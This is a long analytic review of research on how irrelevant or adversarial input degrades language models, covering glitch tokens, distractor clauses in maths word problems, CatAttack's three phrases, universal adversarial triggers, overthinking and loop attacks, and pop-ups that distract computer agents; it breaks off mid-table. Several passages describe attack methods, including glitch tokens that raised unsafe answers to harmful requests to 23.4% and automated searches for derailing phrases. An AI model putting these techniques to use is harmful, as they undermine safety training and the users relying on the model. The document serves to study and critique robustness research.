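In most of these failures, the model gets only one string wrong. The unrelated answers that made " SolidGoldMagikarp" famous account for under 1% of GPT-4's failures. Some entries hardly belong on the list, since declining to repeat a slur looks like the result of safety training and "wurden" is a common German word.

Other results look more like a collapse. When Li and colleagues set no limit on length, replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal ones. They also asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered properly when they wrote "The Nitrome", but removing the space turned the name into a single glitch token, and the model wrote about curry. Losing that one word ruined the whole answer because the question was about the name, whereas the sentence about Jeff Dean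 was an irrelevant addition.

A test in the GlitchPatch paper comes closer to measuring a non-local effect. Tang and colleagues put 500 glitch tokens into sentences for each of three models and asked questions that depended only on the surrounding words. They wanted to check that their repair didn't harm the models' reading of those words. If glitch tokens often disrupted that reading, the repair should have raised accuracy, but accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Most glitch tokens therefore don't seem to disrupt how a model reads the text around them.

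Safety training may be an exception. When the same researchers inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. With GlitchPatch, this fell to 6.1% on the same requests. One deliberately inserted, badly learned token apparently changed how the models treated the entire request.

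## An irrelevant clause in a maths word problem

Most glitch tokens leave the surrounding text readable. A clause of ordinary words can be more disruptive if it seems to belong in a calculation. Researchers have studied this most closely in school maths problems, where one irrelevant fact can make a model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise be right.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age, which is 24. The altered version has the same answer but includes an extra sentence, just before the question, stating that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago.

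They altered 100 problems in this way, using many different sentences for each. They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a worked example leads the model to write out its steps. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. This comparison probably overstates the damage a little. Each problem had already been solved by at least one prompting method, so some were lucky successes that any rewording might have undone. They also didn't test a neutral sentence for comparison.

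Only 6% of the problems were solved correctly with every added sentence. This is a harsh standard because each problem had about 40 variations. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each variation would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

Irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy most when they were on the same topic as the problem. Accuracy was 63.1% with these sentences and 80.7% with sentences on another topic. Accuracy also fell, but by less, when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character, such as a neighbour, or used a number similar in size to those in the problem.

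In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, which comes to $48 a year. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With one prompting method, the model treated a bar of soap as lasting ten months and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it didn't use the ten-month figure, but it left out that each bar lasts two months and answered $96. The second error is a non-local effect, because the added sentence changed how the model handled a fact elsewhere in the problem.

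### The five small kiwis

A year later, in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote irrelevant clauses that were harder to dismiss. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added "NoOp" statements, which seem relevant but require no operation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, 190 in total. The NoOp version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were "a bit smaller than average". Llama3-8B and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, both subtracted the five and answered 185.

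These are the accuracies, in per cent, of some of the models tested:

| Model | Templates without the clause | With a NoOp clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The paper's often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is Phi-3-mini's fall, in percentage points, from 83.7% on the original GSM8K to its NoOp score. The drop is 62.7 points when measured from its score on the templates without the clause. Some of the published scores need checking, because three open models each have exactly the same NoOp score and standard deviation before and after instruction tuning.

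Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models try to reproduce steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reason logically. They pointed out that models often turn statements into operations regardless of context, for instance multiplying whenever a "discount" appears. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, barely helped some but helped others a good deal.

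The researchers also found that accuracy fell when they changed only the numbers in a problem. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the difference is not statistically significant under another test that critics prefer. Extra complexity does not explain every failure. o1-preview scored 94.0% on problems with two additional clauses that affected the answer, but 77.4% on problems with one additional clause that did not.

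### Adding more distractors

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls the number of distractors. A program first draws a graph of quantities and their dependencies. It picks a route to the answer, then adds quantities off that route. These distractors cannot change the answer, because nothing on the route depends on them. For example, if the Arts Campus has three supermarkets, the Science Park has one more, and the question is how many the Science Park has, then the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus is a distractor.

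On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of cases with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. These scores are low partly because one wrong step fails the whole problem, and accuracy on final answers dropped less. Fifteen distractors also make a problem much longer, and the benchmark has no comparison with neutral text of the same length, so some of the drop may be due to length.

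The paper also reports that errors grow in proportion to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, the reported δ is about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones. The second figure does not fit the scores above. Going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, which would push Grok's 57% error rate with one distractor above 100%. The actual rise to 81% implies a δ of about 0.13. More distractors clearly do more harm, but the claim that the harm grows faster in longer problems needs better support.

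### A number that looks usable

A NoOp clause could mislead a model just by making the problem longer or adding a number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) separated these effects. The original NoOp problems were never released, so Qu and Gomes had Claude Opus 4.7 propose new clauses for the templates and chose one for each template by hand.

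For every clause, they also wrote a length-matched filler that keeps the number but gives it no apparent use. In the kiwi problem, this filler might mention that Oliver wore a shirt with a 5 on it. A second filler contains no number. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each addition when the models wrote out their steps.

| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
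|---|---|---|---|
| Filler without a number | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filler with the number | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| NoOp | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| Clause that requires one more step | 3.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 |

Llama's score fell by about one point because of the extra length, about four more because of the number, and another twelve because the number seemed useful. The clause lowers scores mainly because it looks like something to calculate with. In all three models, a useless clause of this kind lowered the score more than a clause that added a step.

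In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) added unrelated sentences to maths problems and also found that numbers matter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 94.1% on GSM8K, 94.0% with one added sentence that had no number, and 84.5% with one that did. However, the sentences with numbers came from other GSM8K problems and those without were general facts, so the two kinds also differ in how much they sound like part of a maths problem.

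### Four stages of a solution

Qu and Gomes then looked inside Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, to find where the answer goes wrong. They argue that the model solves a word problem in four stages. In their example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out how much she earns in a day.

| Stage | Result | Complete by layer |
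|---|---|---|
| Schema | A daily amount, two uses for it, and the rest sold at a fixed price | 22 |
| Operation plan | (x − y − z) × u | 36 |
| Operands | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 |
| Computation | 18 | 80 |

To find these boundaries, they made the model answer without writing out any steps, recorded its internal values just before the answer, and trained simple classifiers to read information from those values. At layer 22, the classifiers' accuracy at detecting names and objects from the story fell from 78% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The problem's numbers became readable at layer 40, with 77% accuracy, and accuracy on the answer reached 93% by the last layer.

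The classifiers detected no new information at layer 36, although the similarity between different problems changed sharply there. A plan can take many equivalent forms, so the researchers had no single correct label to train a classifier on. They tested this stage with activation patching instead, using pairs of problems that differed by one required operation.

At one layer at a time, they replaced the internal values for the whole question with those from the other problem, then let the model write its answer. They measured the effect on the log-probability of one problem's correct answer:

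(patched − original) / (other problem − original)

A result of 1 means the patch carried over the other problem's value completely, and 0 means it had no effect. The result stayed near 1 up to layer 22 and fell to 0.21 by layer 36. By then, the rest of the model had already taken the operations from the question, so the replacement came too late. When the two problems needed the same operations but had different numbers, the result was still 0.62 at layer 39 and dropped to 0.26 at layer 40.

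They used the same method on 346 pairs in which Llama had solved the filler version but failed the NoOp version. Putting the filler's values into the NoOp run fully restored the right answer's probability up to layer 22, as expected, since an early patch amounts to giving the model the filler problem. The patch's effect had fallen to 0.10 by layer 36, so the clause had interfered in the layers where the model forms its plan, before it filled in the numbers. The result was much the same with the filler that has no number, and Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern in their own planning layers.

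### Doubling heads and switching them off

Next, Qu and Gomes searched for the attention heads involved. In each failed solution, they found the first sentence that used the distractor's number and took its opening token as the start of the mistake. They scored each head by adding up, over every token in the NoOp clause,

attention to that token × how much its content favours the start of the mistake

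Between layers 23 and 36, a positive score marked the 163 heads whose output favoured the mistake, and a negative score marked the 134 whose output opposed it. The researchers doubled each group's output on NoOp problems the model had failed, and switched each group off on ordinary problems it had solved. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each change.

| Heads changed | Failed NoOp problems, heads doubled | Solved problems, heads off |
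|---|---|---|
| 134 that write against the distractor | 51 | 47 |
| 163 that write for it | 33 | 6 |
| Both groups | 45 | 2 |
| Random heads from other layers | 19 | 98 |

Every NoOp problem in this test had already failed and, as with the repaired glitch tokens, some borderline cases would probably pass after almost any change. The 19% from doubling random heads shows how often that happens, so only the other 32 points of the 51% can be credited to the choice of heads.

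Even correcting 51% of the failures would not be a large gain overall. Llama failed 22% of NoOp problems, so correcting half of those would raise its accuracy by about 11 points, provided that doubling the heads caused no new failures. Qu and Gomes do not report whether it did.

Doubling the heads that write *for* the distractor also helped, probably because it strengthens the right plan as well as the wrong one, and the model sometimes follows the right one. The score measures only a head's direct effect on one token, through its attention to one clause, whereas doubling a head strengthens everything it does throughout the solution, including its reading of the useful parts of the problem. These 163 heads do much of the planning, since accuracy on solved problems falls to 6% without them.

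The model's mistakes without these heads also suggest that the heads are involved in planning. Two people read 60 failed solutions from each condition without knowing which heads were off. With both groups off, 91% of the failures were planning errors, compared with 10% for random heads. One problem says that fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city. With random heads off, the model planned correctly but made an arithmetic error, answering 5,570 instead of 5,572, while with the planning heads off it answered 398.

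The rescue worked much less well in the other two models. In Gemma, doubling the two groups recovered 31% and 37% of failed problems, compared with 22% for random heads. In Qwen, it recovered 26% and 24%, compared with 21% for random heads, which is well within the margin of error. Switching off the heads seriously impaired both models, but in Qwen the group that writes against the distractor mattered more. There is good evidence that planning fails in all three models, but the evidence that strengthening particular heads can repair it is good only for Llama.

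### Pattern matching or a bad plan?

Qu and Gomes say their account reconciles the NoOp failures with evidence that models solve problems in an orderly way. A model that only matched a problem's surface to remembered solutions would have no obvious reason to drop the names, choose the operations and then fill in the numbers. One of these steps can fail while the others work.

But finding the stage that fails does not explain how that stage chooses an operation. If a model has seen many problems in which a clause like "but five of them were..." led to a subtraction, its planning heads may have learned to subtract after such a clause. Such pattern matching inside an orderly process would fit both sets of results. Researchers could settle the matter by varying how often a phrase accompanies an operation in the training data and checking whether the model's plans change, but neither paper does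 this.

Other evidence for pattern matching can also be interpreted in more than one way. When Sun, Dai and colleagues removed the question from GSM8K problems, o3 still gave the expected answer 35% of the time, and every model tested scored between 20% and 37%. They take this as a sign of memorisation, which may be part of the explanation because the test is public. But some of the missing questions are easy to guess. If a man buys a house, repairs it and its value rises, the question is probably about his profit.

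When Shi and colleagues took 20 answers to each altered problem, at least one was right for 99.7% of the problems. Even with 20 attempts, guessing alone could hardly produce that figure, because the problems take several steps and have open-ended numerical answers. The result fits poorly with the claim that models cannot reason at all, since the model could usually find the right solution, even though it did not reliably select it.

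### When the extra clause might matter

Some NoOp failures are less clear-cut than the kiwi problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues give a problem in which someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. It asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60, because a later donation does not change what the buyer paid. Both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items and answered $39. The wording ties the donation to the question, and a student might reasonably assume that the teacher meant it to count.

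In another example, o1-preview made a plain mistake. Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the problem adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but the model subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

Automatic generation makes bad answer keys more likely. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo write extra conditions and check them. In one rejected draft, a girl saving for a wallet gets another $2 from her grandparents, which changes the answer from $5 to $3. The checker caught that error, but its comment on a lottery problem refers to a serial number that isn't in the problem. Llama2-7B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 40.2% on the finished problems. Without a human check of the whole set, some of that drop could come from wrong answer keys.

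Ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of Qu and Gomes's results, because each clause appears in many versions of the same problem with different names and numbers. If ambiguous wording caused the failures, the model should fail most of those versions, but with Gemma and Qwen, many templates produced only one failure.

Text that contains no part of the answer can also be useful. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, and its top answers were "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia came first, the top answers changed to Spanish and related words. The added sentence had made clear what kind of answer was needed. A model that ignored everything it did not need for the calculation would lose this kind of help.

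### Newer models

Leading models of 2025 still solved most problems when sentences with numbers from unrelated problems were added. In Sun, Dai and colleagues' tests, one such sentence lowered o3's accuracy on GSM8K from 97.4% to 95.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 97.2% to 95.2%. With twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones, both still scored about 94%. At the same ratio, o3's accuracy fell more on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, from 88.7% to 80.7%.

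Even these small losses may not all be reasoning errors. In one published example, o3 correctly counted 44 castles, then worked out the cost of a payment plan and a number of paintball guns, both from two sentences added to the problem. A grading program that took the last number as the answer would mark the castle problem wrong.

Clauses that seem relevant are a harder test, and there is less evidence about them for recent models. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points when distractors were added to Bengali maths problems. Distractors about entities related to the main one caused the most errors. The best model in that study was Qwen 3-8B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Nearly every model lost accuracy in Akimitsu's microeconomics test, which suggests that the problem was still widespread in 2026.

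Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, put the irrelevant material in a partly finished solution instead of in the problem. Across 13 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy fell by no more than 6%. This fits the idea that distractors do most of their harm while a model is still choosing its plan, but it is only weak support because the paper's example of a partial solution already contains the correct answer.

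None of these papers gives NoOp scores for the leading models of 2026. The strongest model with a score in them is o1-preview, which lost 15 points on NoOp in 2024.

### What helps

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may ignore irrelevant information. In Shi and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. Including a distractor in the worked example instead raised it to 76.8%, and doing both raised it to 78.1%. Neither change clearly harmed accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems.

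Taking the most common of 20 answers worked better, raising accuracy to 88.1%. Combining this with a prompt that breaks the problem into smaller questions raised accuracy to 93.4%. Voting added only one point to chain-of-thought accuracy on the original problems, so most of the improvement came from reducing errors caused by the irrelevant sentence. The method requires 20 solutions to every problem, and even then, fewer than half of the problems were answered correctly regardless of which sentence was added.

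Worked examples have helped less with NoOp clauses. When Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved NoOp problems, Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This may be because NoOp clauses are harder to set aside. Shi and colleagues' example adds someone else's four peaches to a question about apples, whereas the small kiwis in the NoOp problem are among the fruit the model has to count.

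Mirzadeh and colleagues also doubt that further training would fix the problem, but their training experiment used clauses that added necessary steps, not irrelevant ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 30,000 generated problems and tested it with and without distractors. These are the percentages of solutions in which every step was right, for problems of up to 15 steps:

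| Training problems | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 82.0 | 35.9 |
| Few distractors | 67.3 | 64.8 |
| Many distractors | 82.3 | 78.0 |

Training with many distractors removed most of the weakness without reducing accuracy on ordinary problems. But the same program generated the training and test problems, so the model may have learned to recognise that program's distractors instead of irrelevant facts in general. The benefit was much smaller on problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, where accuracy with distractors rose only from 13.2% to 18.6%. Adding a second model to score partial solutions, and continuing only the most promising ones, raised that accuracy to 24.2%.

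## A sentence about cats added to maths questions

The clause about small kiwis misleads models because it seems to belong in the calculation. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) reported in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* that unrelated sentences, such as one about how much cats sleep, can also mislead reasoning models. They found that errors tripled, a result news sites repeated, but most of that increase comes from giving the models three chances to answer incorrectly.

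The idea that one fixed phrase could spoil almost any input is older. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings of words that push a model towards a chosen wrong answer whatever text they are added to. They started with a filler such as "the the the", put it in front of a batch of examples, and replaced each word with the one that gave the lowest value of

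(e′ − e) · ∇L

Here e is the embedding of the current word, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, and L is the model's loss for the wrong answer, which falls as that answer becomes more likely. The gradient ∇L, averaged over the batch, serves the same purpose as the gradient in GlitchMiner's search for glitch tokens. Computing it requires white-box access.

After many rounds, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these words in front of positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another task, models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where the second sentence does follow, putting "nobody" in front of it cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three models, one of which had not been used in the search. "Nobody" could arguably change what a sentence means, but "championship" also cut accuracy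 to below 1%. Wallace and colleagues traced these failures to biases in the training data, where certain words tend to appear with certain labels.

### Finding three phrases on a cheaper model

Rajeev and colleagues' method, CatAttack, needs only a model's answers. Running thousands of trials on a reasoning model is expensive because it writes a long solution before each answer. The researchers therefore searched for sentences to add using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then tested the ones they found on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company.

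The researchers began with 2,000 maths problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong. For each of the others, GPT-4o proposed text to add before or after the problem, V3 answered, and another model judged the answer. If the answer was right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. V3 gave a wrong answer on 574 of the remaining 1,618 problems, or 35%.

Much of this could be chance. If V3 answered 2% of harmless variations incorrectly, it would get 33% of the problems wrong at least once in 20 tries.

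R1 then failed 114 of the 574 altered problems. The paper doesn't report how often R1 failed the original versions, which matters because the search had selected problems that V3 found difficult. The researchers checked the 114 failures by hand and found that only 60% of those problems had kept their original meaning after being altered. In about a fifth of that 60%, R1's answer matched the researchers' own, so the automatic judge or the answer key was presumably wrong. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures.

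From these, they picked three phrases that could follow any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

### Three chances to fail

The main test used 225 problems from nine sources, ranging from school exercises to olympiads. R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, answered each version of a problem six times. Rajeev and colleagues reported the results as multiples of each model's ordinary error rate. That rate was 1.5% for R1 and, judging from the published multiples, about 2.8% for the distilled model. The table also shows the error rates that these multiples imply.

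| Added phrase | R1, multiple | R1, error rate | Distilled model, multiple | Distilled model, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving advice | 1.7 | 2.6% | 1.94 | 5.5% |
| Cat fact | 1.0 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 3.5% |
| "Around 175?" | 2.0 | 3.0% | 1.24 | 3.5% |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 4.5% | 2.83 | 8.0% |

The tripling comes from the last row, which counts a problem as failed if any of the three phrases led to a wrong answer. That gives the model three chances to fail, while the ordinary error rate gives it one. If a model fails a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in three is

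1 − (1 − p)³

This is 4.4% for R1 (p = 0.015) and 8.2% for the distilled model (p = 0.028). The reported rates are 4.5% and 8.0%, so three phrases with no effect could have produced almost the same results.

But the tries are not independent, because a model that fails a hard problem once is more likely to fail it again. Suppose that R1's 1.5% error rate came entirely from 3% of the problems, each of which it failed half the time. In three tries, it would then fail at least once on 87.5% of those problems, or 2.6% of the whole set. If R1 always failed the same problems, three tries would give the same 1.5% as one. The combined rate expected by chance therefore lies between 1.5% and 4.4%.

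The failures in the table appear to overlap. If they were independent, R1's three error rates would combine to 6.9%, well above the reported 4.5%. So the calculation that assumes independent tries probably overstates what chance alone would produce, and some of the increase may be real.

The separate rows are a better guide to the size of the effect. On average, a single phrase multiplied R1's errors by about 1.6, adding less than one error per hundred answers. The rest of the tripling, a further factor of about 1.9, comes from counting a question as failed if any of its three answers was wrong. For the distilled model, the two factors are 1.5 and 1.9.

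Rajeev and colleagues did allow for some chance variation by running the original problems ten times to measure the ordinary error rate. They could have used the same runs to find how often R1 fails at least once in three tries without an added phrase, but they don't report this. The argument also assumes that the 1.5% is an average over single runs, which is the natural reading. If it were instead the share of problems R1 failed at least once in ten runs, the original problems would have had more chances to produce an error than the problems with added phrases, and the tripling would understate the phrases' effect.

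The paper also gives no margin of error. With 1,350 answers per phrase, R1 would have made about 20 errors at its ordinary rate and about 40 with the "175" question. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance if every answer were independent, but it could come from just three or four problems that R1 began to fail every time. The comparison of problem sources is even weaker. Their error rates add up to 8.0%, so they seem to be shares of the whole test. In that case, the 2% for Chinese school problems and the 0.5% for GSM8K differ by only three or four problems.

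### The cat fact and the other two phrases

According to the abstract, adding the cat fact to any maths problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In the results table of the same version of the paper, the cat fact leaves R1's error rate unchanged (a multiple of 1.0) and multiplies the distilled model's by 1.24. The abstract also describes the combined result as an increase of more than 300%, but a rise from 1.5% to 4.5% is an increase of 200%.

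Some press reports added to the confusion. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* first linked the tripled error rate to simple phrases like the one about cats, though it later correctly attributed the rise to three phrases. heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models* described the combined figure as the error rate when all three phrases were used, which could suggest that the researchers added all three to the same problem.

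The other two phrases are less irrelevant than they look. In one of the paper's examples, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to recover the cost. Her monthly revenue must be $4,000. With the saving advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which is what one gets by assuming that the $2,500 a month she puts towards the cost is only 80% of her profit:

2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625

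V3 apparently set aside 20% of Kim's profit as savings. This is the same kind of mistake as subtracting the small kiwis, because the advice contains a number the model can use in a problem about money.

The "175" question suggests an answer. Without the question, R1 correctly found a length of 61 in a geometry problem. With it, R1's written solution applied a theorem to the wrong pair of lengths and reached 94, which failed R1's own check. R1 then chose 175, explaining that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". The question may not have caused the geometry mistake, but it clearly influenced the final answer. R1 treated it as a hint, as a student might if a teacher asked it.

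In another example, adding the "175" question after a problem about two men's weights changed V3's answer from 171.43 to 160. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. Bob therefore weighs 160 pounds and Jim 40, so the added question changed V3's answer from wrong to right. Either the researchers printed the example the wrong way round or their answer key was wrong. A few such mistakes would matter in a test where the ordinary error rate amounts to three or four problems in 225.

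The cat fact is the only one of the three phrases with no plausible use in a maths problem, so it serves as a rough neutral control. Since it left R1's error rate unchanged, the errors caused by the other two probably depend on their content, not merely on the presence of an extra sentence. This fits Sun, Dai and colleagues' results with unrelated sentences that contained no number.

### Larger multiples in the conference version

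Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* describes a later version of the study, for the COLM 2025 conference, that used 1,000 GSM8K problems and more models, including Mistral and Phi-4. Wrong answers became up to 700% more likely, or eight times as common.

Giving a model three chances to err can, by itself, at most triple its error rate. An eightfold rise would therefore require a real effect from at least one phrase, unless the starting rate was so low that the multiple is unreliable. Weights & Biases gives no starting rates, so the actual loss of accuracy is unknown. The study's published code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, also defines the attack's success as a multiple of the baseline error rate, but it prints accuracy with and without each phrase as well.

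The later version also tested defences. Telling a model to ignore unrelated statements reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Fine-tuning made some models more robust, but they still failed with phrases that were not in the training data.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-phrase test on models from late 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work uses different kinds of distractor. The pattern in *Lost in the Noise* suggests that a cat fact would be among the mildest distractors, because it has little to do with the question. In the same study, a training method called RARE made models follow distractors less often in their reasoning and produced higher accuracy than training that rewarded only correct answers.

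A good replication would need many more problems. If a model answers each problem once, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1.5% to 3% requires about 1,500 problems in each condition. Using the same problems in both conditions and repeating the runs would help, but repeated runs cannot make up for having too few different problems. The replication would also need a neutral sentence for comparison, and a combined error rate measured over the same number of tries with and without the phrases. Large tests are feasible. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) collected 2.9 million chains of reasoning from nine models, using only problems that all nine had solved, although it changed the models' own unfinished reasoning rather than the question.

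### Longer answers

An added phrase can do harm even when the answer is right, by making the model write more. Users then wait longer, and someone has to pay for the extra tokens. Rajeev and colleagues measured how often answers to the altered problems exceeded the original length by different multiples:

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
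| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

In the geometry example, R1's response grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. But a reasoning model's answers to the same question also vary in length from one run to the next, and the paper does not report by how much. It also counts only the answers that became longer. If as many answers had shrunk by the same factors, the phrases would have had no overall effect on length.

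Variation between runs could explain much of R1's result. Suppose the lengths of its answers to one problem follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of about 1.6. Even without an added phrase, a second answer would then be more than 1.5 times as long as the first in 28% of comparisons, and more than twice as long in 16%. Those rates almost exactly match the reported ones, but the calculation predicts that only 2.3% would be more than four times as long, about half the reported share. Nobody has shown that R1 varies this much. For the distilled model, the factor would have to be about four to produce the 42%. That seems too large, so the phrases probably did lengthen its answers.

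Text designed to waste computation has larger effects. In *OverThink* (2025), attackers hide decoy problems in documents that a model consults. Rajeev and colleagues report that this can make the model generate up to 46 times as many tokens. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also inserts extra problems, and counts a model as distracted if it spends any tokens solving them, even if it then does the original task. Unlike the cat fact, these attacks give the model another task.

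An attacker can also add a suffix that gets a model stuck repeating itself. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) tests RADAR, a detector that looks for such loops as the model writes. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) shows that a single token such as "!!!!!" can stall a model's reasoning if attackers can alter the model beforehand.

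## A pop-up on a computer agent's screen

A computer agent's mistakes affect its later steps because each action changes the screen it works from next, whereas a model that gets one maths question wrong can still get the next one right.

Computer agents operate ordinary software on a user's behalf. The user gives an instruction, such as to make Bing the browser's default search engine. The agent then takes a screenshot, a vision-language model chooses an action, and a program carries it out with the mouse or keyboard. A typical action is click(x, y), where x and y give a position on the screen in pixels. These steps repeat until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit.

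At each step the model receives the instruction, the current screenshot and a record of earlier steps. If it misreads the screen, a wrong click may open the wrong menu, and the record of that click then becomes part of its input at every later step. Sun and colleagues, who built the AgentHijack benchmark, simulated a stray mouse click while the specialised agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B was creating a file. The click opened a menu, and the agent used it to try to save a file that did not exist yet. When they minimised all the windows during another task, the agent attributed the change to its own last action.

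### One screen, one decision

In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether non-malicious clutter on a screen could distract agents. They built 1,198 test cases, each with a goal and a screenshot, and asked the agent for only the next action. In 662 of them, a pop-up covered part of an online shop's homepage. GPT-4 wrote the pop-ups' contents, which included advertisements, notifications and alerts. The right action was to close the pop-up or press a button such as "No thanks". The researchers counted an agent as distracted if it followed the pop-up's suggestion, and counted its action as invalid if it matched nothing available on the screen.

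The researchers also ran a version in which the agent received a written list of the available actions, so that it no longer had to find the buttons itself. These are the results for the pop-up cases, in per cent:

| Model | Correct | Distracted | Correct, with list | Distracted, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 6.5 | 73.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 21.7 |
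| CogAgent | 52.7 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 53.3 |
| GLM-4v | 4.5 | 59.1 | 11.3 | 57.5 |
| SeeClick | 6.6 | 2.2 | 78.3 | 12.4 |

A low distraction rate can simply mean an agent is incompetent. SeeClick followed the pop-up in only 2.2% of cases because 91.2% of its actions were invalid. The list helped SeeClick a great deal but made GPT-4o four times as likely to follow the pop-up. Failing to see the right button is therefore not the main reason GPT-4o gets distracted.

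The experiment has no version without the pop-up, so it cannot show how many correct actions the pop-up prevented. It also stops after one decision, so an agent has no chance to recover from a mistake or to make it worse.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, also tested single decisions, but froze agents partway through longer tasks and presented everything as text. Their pop-ups appeared in the accessibility tree, a written description of the elements on a screen. Most models followed the pop-up 0% to 2% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8.2% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may notice more and so be slightly easier to distract. But GPT-4o's rate was zero and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.1%, so the pattern may be specific to the Claude models. Small differences between models are unreliable because another model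 did the scoring and agreed with human judges on only about 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark.

They attribute the low rates partly to using text instead of pixels. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ma and colleagues' models were distracted more often with the written list. The goals also differed. In Ma and colleagues' pop-up cases, the user only wanted to browse the website, which gives an agent little reason to prefer one button over another. The next step is clearer for an agent halfway through a specific task.

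### Nine disturbances on a working desktop

AgentHijack lets agents carry on after a mistake. It uses OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, and a program checks at the end whether the computer is in the state the user wanted. Sun and colleagues ran every task under nine kinds of disturbance. These are the percentages of tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed:

| Disturbance | Tasks completed |
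|---|---|
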